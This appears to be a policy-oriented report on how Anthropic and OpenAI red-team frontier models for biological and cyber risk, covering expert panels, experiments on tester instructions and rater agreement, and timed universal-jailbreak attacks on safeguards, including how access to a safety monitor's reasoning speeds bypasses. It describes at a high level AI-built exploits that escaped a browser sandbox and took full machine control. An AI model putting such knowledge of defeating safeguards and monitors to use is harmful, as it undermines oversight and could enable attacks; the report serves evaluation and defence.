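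The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached the higher threshold came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered form of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

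That interpretation is reasonable, but six teams cannot establish it. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, so the order is no evidence that generalists do better. Anthropic also describes no teams that worked without the model, so the result doesn't rule out that specialists had little advantage on this task to begin with. The estimate of working days doesn't make up for this, because the graders judged how long the work would have taken and didn't time anyone doing it.

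The panels used an earlier helpful-only version, while the crop exercise used the final Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the higher threshold but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It cited the crop exercise, the experts' praise and a strong result on an automated test about virus shells as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement as evidence that it had not. Anthropic also discounted the high scores, because models tend to do less well in real work than in tests and because getting the best science out of them takes considerable expertise. It could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work.

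The red team's findings did not change the model's formal classification, but they did affect who could use its biological abilities. The company tightened its safeguards by adding filters to Fable 5 that block frontier biology research and pass the user to a less capable Claude model, and it began a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access. It judged the risk of novel weapons low but higher than for any previous model. It also thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model.

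### What changed in Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Three months later Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, and the specialists came out slightly ahead. According to Anthropic, the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists could largely overcome the gap in expertise but that specialists kept a modest edge. For example, the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had failed to flag. The order of the groups reversed on the same task with a similar model, as one would expect if five or six teams are too few to measure a small difference. Together, the two rounds support the claim that the groups performed about equally with the model's help, but they don't show how large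 the gap would have been without it.

The expert panels' findings were more consistent. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor rated the newer model equal or worse. Anthropic's in-house STEM Fellows tried to design a novel agent with its help, but their plans were only marginally feasible. The experts also noticed that the model's errors had changed. It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, which only someone who knew the field would catch. A benchmark that checked whether the cited papers existed would have recorded the improvement but missed the misreadings. Anthropic counted these misreadings, along with poor judgement about technical detail, as further reasons to place the model below the higher threshold. It kept the safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5.

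The 5.1 report gives more detail about scoring than the Mythos 5 report, which only summarises what the panels found. It prints the rating scales and charts the individual scores. But it is less clear about who took part, and it does not mention a Deloitte panel or give a result for the scenario trial with three-person teams. Anthropic may have dropped both, or run them and left them out of the report.

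An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants, work with third parties to develop new tests for the higher threshold, and conduct independent risk assessments. The reviewers believed the newest automated test for that threshold dated from Anthropic's May report on Claude Opus 4.8. The advice on human evaluations fits the results of the crop exercise. Another five teams would do little to settle whether the model removes the specialists' advantage. A larger exercise would be more useful, especially if some teams had to work without the model.

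For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic gave teams different problems, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen in the bacteriophage scenario and fourteen in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders had not yet given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

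These figures are not comparable with those from the crop exercise. They are much lower than the average of 72.5 days' work that teams produced with Mythos 5, but this is more likely because the tasks were different than because Mythos 5.2 is less useful. The feasibility scores are just as easy to misread, because 3 was the top mark on the scale that the 5.1 panels used but is a poor mark out of ten. Each exercise may have made sense by itself, but anyone who used these numbers to track Anthropic's models through the year would be badly misled.

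Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold but complained that Anthropic had not explained what score would have changed its mind. He called marginal judgements of this kind "a function of vibes". That is a little harsh, since Anthropic gives its reasons and names the weaknesses it considers disqualifying. But his complaint is sound, because a company that sets no decision rule in advance can always find some remaining weakness in the next model, and the experts' ratings cannot show that it is wrong to do so.

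The threshold also changed during the year. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the company's previous risk report. A regulator comparing two of Anthropic's decisions therefore has to check whether the company used the same threshold as well as the same test. Access arrangements changed less. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone could use Fable 5.2 with its biological and cyber safeguards, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2.

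### GPT-6 Astra past its threshold

OpenAI's cyber experts, by contrast, could see whether an attack worked. Astra's browser attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to confine web content, and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. Within 12 hours, Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a machine running a hardened operating system. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws, and informed the maintainers of the affected software.

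A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company's system card, concluded that Astra met the threshold and described its abilities in terms close to the first test. That test requires "many" systems, however, and the browser and the operating system are only two. OpenAI mentions "several" evaluations on targets that included these two but does not state how many other systems Astra attacked or how often it failed. Those numbers matter because two successes in two attempts would be stronger evidence than two in twenty.

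OpenAI's two documents also describe the operating-system attack differently. *Path to Astra* reports that the model combined several flaws to gain full control, but the system card describes a finished exploit that used one of the flaws Astra had found. The two accounts may refer to different exploits. The difference matters for judging the model's skill, because linking several flaws is usually harder than using one, and outsiders cannot resolve it while OpenAI withholds the technical details.

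Whether Astra broke the browser "without human intervention" is also debatable. The experts gave it no ideas about how to attack, but they noticed that the first build lacked some protections and directed Astra to the official release. One could fairly call this a new assignment, since Astra still had to work out the attack itself. One could also call it intervention, since a model acting alone might have stopped after 29 hours with an exploit that failed against ordinary users' browsers.

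Irregular's results are useful because they include the failures. Its FrontierCyber suite sets goals against real software and hardware without planting flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty category. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide to how models perform.

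Astra also broke into a browser component in Irregular's tests, but Irregular had switched the sandbox off and noted that a complete attack would need another exploit to escape it. OpenAI's experts reported an attack that did escape, which partly reconciles their success with Irregular's finding that Astra had not beaten any fully hardened target. OpenAI's system card mentions the browser flaws in its summary of Irregular's work but leaves out that the sandbox was off, a detail included in Irregular's own publication. Irregular does not state how many specialists took part or how long they worked, however, so publication by an outside tester doesn't guarantee a full account of the method.

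Automated tests supported the same conclusion, but less directly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different known one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra also did well on this version and found two unknown flaws. The expert-led attacks on current software gave more direct evidence for a threshold about unknown flaws, because the model could not have memorised the answer.

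OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical is reasonable given all the evidence, though the browser and operating-system tests alone would be weak support for "many" hardened systems. Wrongly classifying a model as Critical delays the company and causes legitimate users some inconvenience, but failing to classify one that is Critical could give attackers exploits against software that millions of people use.

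Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It first opened the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through a programme for defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round the safeguards on cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had suspected that Astra might be Critical before it finished testing, and it does not say when the expert-led tests took place. Those tests may therefore have prompted some of the delay, or only confirmed a decision the company was already preparing to make.

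Neither company's experts stopped a release. Anthropic's model stayed below the company's higher threshold and OpenAI's crossed the highest level in its framework, yet both companies responded by adding safeguards and limiting access to the most dangerous abilities. This is consistent with their policies, which use thresholds to determine what protection a model needs, not to automatically forbid its release. A regulator therefore can't judge the value of a red team by counting cancelled launches.

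### Real differences and missing information

Some of the variation between these exercises has good reasons. A security expert can run an exploit and see whether it takes control of the computer, but Anthropic could not test its biological designs before launch. Its experts had to judge whether a plan looked workable, so the rating scale and the choice of graders matter much more in biology. A single procedure for both fields would either require proof that biologists cannot safely produce or rely on security experts' opinions where they could run a test.

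The different rules on how much experts may help also follow from the threat models. If Anthropic had told its biologists to limit their help, as OpenAI told its security experts, it would have learned little about whether the model could replace a rare specialist on a human team. The crop exercise makes sense as a safer way to compare specialists with generalists, even though it seems far removed from weapons.

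Earlier evidence also affects how much effort developers put into testing. Anthropic explains that when it already has the safeguards a threshold would require, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold. This leaves experts more time for questions that could change a decision. A short passage in a system card may therefore reflect a settled issue rather than a careless test, provided that the safeguards are adequate.

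Other differences are hard to defend on these grounds. Anthropic's testers scored feasibility out of 3 in one exercise, its graders scored it out of 10 in another, and only some of the exercises had independent graders. Nothing about biology explains these differences, and Anthropic could have made its results easier to compare without making the tests less suited to the hazard.

For many blanks in the table, it is impossible to tell whether practice varied or only the reporting did. The companies presumably know how many experts they recruited, but they do not publish the number for most panels. OpenAI may have run a biological red team as thorough as Anthropic's and mentioned it in half a sentence. Anthropic may have used the same rating scales for Mythos 5 as for Mythos 5.1 without publishing them. Treating every blank as an omission in the test would therefore underestimate the companies,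 but there is no evidence that they did good work in every case where the table is blank.

Security justifies withholding exploit details and weapon scenarios, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that six virologists spent 40 hours with a model, or that the model failed against eight of ten targets. The companies already publish such figures for some tests, including the 16-hour limit on the crop exercise and Astra's failures in Irregular's challenges.

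## What experiments show about instructions, testers and raters

The differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises would matter less if experts found the same dangers however a company organised its exercise. Researchers have tested this by changing the written instructions and keeping the rest of the exercise the same. They have also compared different people attacking a model and judging its answers, but with less control over other factors. Hardly any of this work involved virologists or exploit developers, so a regulator has to consider how far each result applies to them.

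### Instructions

The most detailed evidence comes from the November 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, which combined a review with an experiment. The review covered 38 exercises that relied on people and 190 methods that relied on software. It identified thirteen dimensions, and the experiment focused on four of them: how narrowly instructions name the risk, how long they are, whether they give examples and whether they define harm. The other nine include the system under attack, the testers' role, the method for judging success and the format for findings.

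Practice varies widely, even on simple matters such as pay. Human testers received from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of professional work. Their instructions often set limits, such as a ban on deleting data, whereas AI attackers are often told that no legal or ethical limits apply.

The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

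An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each set, and a standard program refined them over repeated attempts. The researchers used these prompts in 22,500 attacks on five models with downloadable weights, and 20,812 of the attacks produced usable responses. Another model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

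| Instructions | All harms | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named broadly | 18.3 | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 |
| Risk named more narrowly | 16.1 | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| One specific harm named | 17.3 | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| Short | 18.0 | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 |
| Medium length | 14.9 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Long | 19.2 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 |
| With examples | 21.7 | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
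| Without examples | 14.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7 | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 |

Across all harms, examples made the biggest difference, raising success by about seven percentage points. Definitions of harm lowered it by almost four points. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones, and a moderate level of detail about the risk did worse than a low or high level. All four effects were statistically significant, though the effect of definitions was only barely so (p = 0.042).

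Physical harm, the category closest to weapons testing, did not follow the overall pattern. The success rate rose steadily with the length of the instructions and fell as they named the risk more narrowly, while definitions made almost no difference. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the rate fell from 13.9% when the instructions named physical harm in general to about 5% at both narrower levels. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe physical harm triggered the model's refusals. A company that tested only for ricin might therefore think its safeguards were stronger than a vaguer request would have shown.

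The study estimated how much the odds of success typically shift when one factor changes. Changing the target model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31, and changing the kind of harm by about 1.24, so the choice of harm to test for mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Instructions changed the average outcome noticeably, but their four properties together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, which made them a poor guide to whether any particular attack would work. Adding the target, the harm and the original template raised the share explained to about 10%.

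The researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model whose maker they did not name. As a target, it resisted more attacks than the others. In a separate analysis of this target, the length of the instructions had no detectable effect (p = 0.33). The other three properties still did, though two were only barely significant. As the attacker, the frontier model succeeded more often than the original one, and length and level of detail still had detectable effects. Examples and definitions no longer had statistically significant effects when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five templates, but they did once the researchers removed that allowance.

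The study's findings on examples and definitions are its weakest, even though they draw on thousands of attacks. Only the Anthropic and UK templates contained examples, and only the Meta and UK templates defined harm. With just five templates, we can't tell whether the examples helped or whether those two templates were better for some other reason. The finding on how narrowly the risk is named is more reliable, because the researchers deliberately varied this within every template.

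These results apply only indirectly to human experts, because all the attackers were AI models, and Feffer and colleagues state that such simulations cannot replace research with people. They suggest that a formal definition may lower success by making the attacker refuse, which is plausible for a language model but unlikely for a virologist. "Autonomy" harm meant restricting people's control over their own decisions and work, with copyright as the narrower case, and did not include AI systems acting alone. No category covered software exploitation.

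The study also measured the average success of many attacks, whereas an expert panel may need to find only one workable route to a weapon or one browser exploit. Instructions that lower the average could still lead to the most serious discovery. The case for keeping instructions the same when a company compares two models still applies to expert panels, since otherwise the company cannot know whether the model or the instructions produced the difference. If the exact wording is too dangerous to publish, Feffer and colleagues suggest that testers describe it under the thirteen headings, which a developer could do without revealing a weapon scenario.

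### Who attacks the model, and how

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly influence results. The studies they cite support some of these claims better than others.

*STAR* by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) is a Google study on the choice of testers and the instructions they receive. In it, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company model and tried to make it break a content rule. When the task was to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, members of that group made half of the attacks and non-members made the other half. Their success rates did not differ significantly.

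Membership did matter when people judged the conversations. Raters from the targeted group found that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The outsiders' figure is 30% in the paper's text and 39% in its table, so the gap was either 15 points or 6. The gap was clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes alone. A company running this test could therefore have changed its reported failure rate by changing only the raters.

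Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise, and knowledge of virology may not work the same way. Their design is still useful because it separates skill at attacking from skill at judging. In Anthropic's biology panels, the same people did both, so a high score could reflect a capable model, a good questioner or a generous grader.

To direct its attackers, the study gave each one a random combination of up to five requirements, including the rule to break, the degree of hostility and the demographic group. The resulting conversations covered the intended subjects, whereas testers in two earlier exercises with looser instructions often concentrated on misuse or personal data. This suggests that freedom to explore does not broaden coverage, but the comparison is not conclusive because the three exercises differed in more than their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues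 also warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such tight requirements, and propose that experts treat them as starting points. That is sensible for a biology panel, which has to cover agreed risks but also needs room to follow up on unexpected findings.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares people with six automated attacks at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Up to three experienced testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, with up to 30 minutes each. They could talk to the model over several turns, while the automated attacks had to succeed in one. Against three defences built on a small Llama model, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. About 92% of the testers' successes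 took more than one turn.

The comparison does not show that the extra turns caused the gap, because one side consisted of people and the other of software, and they worked under different limits on time and effort. An experiment could isolate the effect of extra turns by giving the same testers one turn for some requests and several for others. Li and colleagues leave that to future work and caution against reading their results as proof that human red-teaming is superior. The gap may have narrowed since, because the methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed include software that attacks over several turns.

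A more durable finding is that automated tests can be a poor guide to how well a defence resists human attackers. One defence, CYGNET, looked stronger than a rival against automated attacks, but human testers broke it more often than the rival. The automated figures for CYGNET came from an earlier paper, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a company choosing between the two on automated scores alone could have picked the one that people could defeat more easily.

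Li and colleagues came closest to testing the value of specialist knowledge when they attacked a model from which its developers had tried to remove hazardous biology. Their testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit. On 43 questions, the testers' success rate was then 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks, but still lower than their own rate on general harmful requests. The researchers suspected that attackers might need specialist experience to recover such knowledge, but did not recruit specialists to test this.

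On tool access, Bengio and colleagues cite HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two standard frameworks for comparing attacks on language models. Both help hold conditions constant, but neither compares the same experts' work with a model that has tools and with one that does not. Common sense suggests that a model with a code debugger will find more flaws than one without, but how much tools change an expert panel's conclusion is still unknown.

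The experiments also lack the comparison that matters most for a legal requirement to use experts, which would give specialists and non-specialists the same model, instructions and hours, and count the dangers each group found. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise compared specialists with generalists, but it measured how well they planned with the model's help, not how well they found its dangers. The case for experts therefore rests mainly on specific errors and abilities that only they are likely to recognise. This is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't show how much expertise is enough.

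### When raters disagree

If two experts reach different conclusions from the same transcripts, a developer cannot treat either expert's score as a plain measurement of the model. The simplest check is the percentage of transcripts on which they agree, but it can be badly misleading for serious findings because these are usually rare.

Suppose two experts each read the same 100 transcripts and flag 15 as dangerous. Both flag 5, each flags 10 that the other passes, and both pass 75, so they agree on 80. Most of that agreement is on transcripts that neither flagged, and each expert flagged only a third of the transcripts that the other considered dangerous.

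Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If each flagged 15% of transcripts at random, both would flag a given transcript 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both would pass it 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

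A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.22 is poor. An expert who flagged nothing would have agreed with a colleague on 85 transcripts, which is more than these two experts agreed on after reading them.

The same problem appears in real data. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the analysis of microscope images, a cell biologist and an AI judge agreed on 97% of the 221 most critical items. But the biologist judged that only eight of these items had failed, and the AI judge caught four of the eight. Kappa was 0.52. A safety team that saw only the 97% figure would not know that its automated judge had missed half of the critical failures.

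Kappa can also mislead. When nearly every item falls into one category, it can be very low even though raters rarely differ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of scientists assess whether the points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, but kappa was 0.12. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81. For the two imaginary experts above, AC1 would be about 0.73. Two companies with identical ratings could therefore truthfully report different levels of agreement, one using kappa (0.22) and the other AC1 (0.73). A protocol should fix the statistic in advance and require the underlying counts, which in this example would show that the experts shared only five findings.

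In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using a shared, calibrated scoring guide with eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual acceptable minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder.

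Adding more raters would not necessarily solve this. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and interviews suggested that they held different views of good care. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Their average score may reflect a position that none of them holds. Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve such disagreement instead of averaging it away.

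Psychiatry may be an unusually hard case because, as the same paper notes, clinicians often disagree about diagnoses even when they have met the patient. Biologists arguing about whether a laboratory step would work can at least appeal to established facts. But whether an entire weapon plan is feasible, or whether a model equals a leading specialist, is much more a matter of judgement. The chemists' very different scores for Mythos 5.1 suggest that raters in the hard sciences disagree too.

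Low agreement also occurs outside psychiatry. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), external experts in psychology, communication and related fields judged simulated conversations. On the four measures that several experts rated, pairs agreed 44% to 73% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two raters, ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. Weidinger and colleagues found an alpha of about 0.5 and traced part of the disagreement to the instructions. For example, raters differed over whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story broke the rules. A clearer rule could settle this without raters having to change their values.

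*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) supports the idea that better written standards help. Two specialists classified the quality of sources using a detailed standard they had not helped to write. On about 150 new items, their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for one part of the standard and 0.69 for the other, just above the study's minimum of 0.67. Classifying a source is easier than judging a weapon plan, and the study did not compare these specialists with others who lacked the standard. Still, it shows that experts can apply someone else's written criteria fairly consistently.

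There is little evidence on whether experts rate more consistently than laypeople. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had both experts and laypeople rate AI analyses of lung-cancer data, and agreement on quality was low within each group. The sample was too small to show which group was more consistent. The two experts' overall scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two AI set-ups being compared. A company could therefore mistake a difference between its experts for a difference between its models.

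### What this supports in a protocol

There is already a strong case for fixing instructions and rating rules in advance, because both can change a result while the model stays the same. At least two people, including someone other than the tester, should rate each important finding independently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, offers sample wording that gives an agreement statistic, the most common source of disagreement, and the types of question on which raters agreed most and least. Developers that already collect individual ratings could publish these details without revealing anything hazardous.

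How to handle disagreement between raters is less clear. Weidinger and colleagues sent a conversation to a third rater when the first two raters' scores differed by at least two points on a four-point scale. The third rater saw both sets of reasons, and the researchers kept all three scores. This seems better than a simple vote, which would discard a danger that only one specialist had recognised. But the researchers did not test whether the third rater's decisions were more accurate, so a regulator could reasonably require a written procedure for disagreement without requiring this one.

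No experiment yet supports a particular number of experts, mix of specialisms or level of tool access for biological or cyber panels. Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices about the help experts may give a model, but no one has measured how that help changes a panel's findings. Experiments on these questions would be easier to start in cybersecurity, where researchers could randomly assign specialists to different instructions or tools and have them attack the same targets with the same model. Counting working exploits would avoid most disputes between raters.

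Biology needs a more careful design, because the result depends on what the experts could have done without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that red-team reports rarely include this baseline. They propose comparing people with only ordinary tools, the model alone, and people working with the model, all on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Few companies could recruit enough virologists on their own, which is a practical reason to run such trials jointly.

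## What timed attacks on safeguards show about testing hours

Working time is the only part of a red-teaming exercise for which several testers have published both the amount and the result. Their figures come from safeguard red-teaming, where an expert can time how long it takes to break a model's protections. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards across many harmful requests.

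### The recorded times

The clearest figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks leading companies' safeguards in partnership with them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using an already public weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new method. By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so its times measure how long safeguards lasted before they failed.

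Times also varied between models of the same period. AISI needed 30 minutes for one recent model and at least ten times as long for a recent model from a different company. On another model, it needed five hours for biological requests but 10 minutes for a different kind of misuse. AISI attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Capability is therefore a poor guide to how long a model's safeguards will last, though a legislature might still want longer tests for more capable models because they could do more harm.

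The other records come from developers' system cards. In July 2025, OpenAI reported three tests of ChatGPT agent, a product that browses websites and completes tasks for users. Its 2026 records come from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic (2026) described the attacks on Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the model's June system card. Some of the testers attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards.

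| Test | People | Time | Version and access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology, OpenAI's panel | 16, all with biosafety-relevant PhDs | Not stated | Pre-release web interface, early safeguards | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| ChatGPT agent, biology, FAR.AI | Not stated | 40 hours over two weeks | Not stated | Three partial weaknesses |
| ChatGPT agent, biology, AISI | Not stated | Four rounds, hours not stated | Prototypes, policy text, the safety monitor's reasoning | Seven universal attacks |
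| GPT-5.5, cyber, AISI | Not stated | Six hours | Not stated | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, cyber, AISI | Not stated | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Policy text, the monitor's reasoning, live filter results | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6, biology and cyber, four private organisations | Not stated | Over a month, hours not stated | The monitor's reasoning, live filter results | Number of findings not stated |
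| Fable 5, cyber, AISI | Not stated | A few hours, then about two days | Launch version of the safeguards | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, cyber, public bounty | Not stated | About 1,000 hours | No programming interface, no rewinding after a block | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |
| Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, cyber, 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | Example tasks | No success on a ransomware task |
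| Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, cyber, Trajectory Labs | Not stated | Five days, then about five more | Example tasks | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber and other safeguards, four private organisations | Not stated | Not stated | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Only the panel of 16 has a published headcount, and OpenAI does not state how long its members worked. VentureBeat reported that the 16 researchers had 40 hours and found seven universal exploits, but OpenAI's card attributes the 40 hours to FAR.AI, a separate outside tester, and the seven universal attacks to AISI. The panel's hours per find therefore cannot be calculated. The number of finds is also uncertain, because OpenAI decided on review that some of the 16 high-scoring submissions might contain only permitted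 material, and it does not say how many those were or how many it fixed.

AISI needed seven hours for a biological jailbreak in 2025 and six for its attack on GPT-5.5. The shorter time doesn't necessarily mean safeguards got weaker, because the two attacks concerned different hazards and the later one also had to work in longer tasks where the model uses tools. AISI warns against using its Fable 5 times to judge that model's relative strength, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of task.

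### What a clean result proves

When testers find nothing, the hours they worked limit how easy the safeguards can be to break. Suppose that finds arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then

e^(−λT)

A 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is about 3, so the bound is

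λ ≤ 3/T

After 40 hours of testing without a find, the upper bound is 0.075 finds per hour, or one every 13 hours. After 1,000 hours without a find, it is 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours. 10a Labs spent 20 hours without success, which gives a bound of one every 6.7 hours. These bounds are the highest rates still reasonably consistent with the test results, and the true rate may be much lower.

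Suppose testers find nothing in 40 hours, and an equally skilled attacker also works for 40 hours. If the true rate were at the bound, the attacker would have a 95% chance of success. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is at most 5%, testers would have to work about 58 times as long as the attacker, or roughly 2,300 hours, without finding anything. A test that finds nothing is therefore good evidence of protection only against attackers who will spend much less effort than the testers did.

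The upper bound on the rate of finds can depend as much on what counts as a find as on the hours tested. In 40 hours, FAR.AI got through some of ChatGPT agent's defences but never all of them. If only a complete bypass counts, it found nothing, and the upper bound is one find every 13 hours. If partial weaknesses count, it made three finds, and the upper bound is about 7.75 divided by the hours tested, or one every five hours.

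A single successful attack also gives only a rough estimate of the average time needed. Under the same assumptions, AISI's one jailbreak of GPT-5.5 after six hours is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours. The gap between AISI's 10-minute and seven-hour attacks is harder to attribute to chance. If both models had been equally difficult to attack, the later attack would have taken at least 42 times as long as the earlier one in only about one in 43 pairs. However, AISI chose that pair to illustrate a trend, so the gap is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

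### When the calculation fails

The formula treats every tester as equally able, which can make a large exercise look far stronger than it was. In a hypothetical exercise, 100 people each work for ten hours. Two of them are skilled enough to break the safeguards in ten hours on average, and the others never would. Only 20 of the 1,000 hours are worked by people who could succeed, so the exercise has a 13.5% chance of finding nothing. If that happens, the developer could report a bound of one find every 333 hours, even though a skilled attacker needs about ten.

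Anthropic's public bounty may have had this problem. It drew about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. Such a crowd is useful for trying many variations, but it is not the same as a specialist who spends a week on one line of attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants also worked under handicaps, including having no programming interface to automate their attacks. A separate private bounty on Fable 5 itself produced no successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions, but the formula cannot be applied because Anthropic does not report the hours spent.

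How much a tester can achieve in an hour also depends on access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI and the private testers see its safety monitor's reasoning and learn immediately how the filters had classified an attempt. In its 2025 work with AISI, OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that testers could examine the others separately. Testers can get more done in an hour under these conditions than through the ordinary product, because they can see why an attack failed. A jailbreak that takes a tester with this access six hours might therefore take an outsider much longer.

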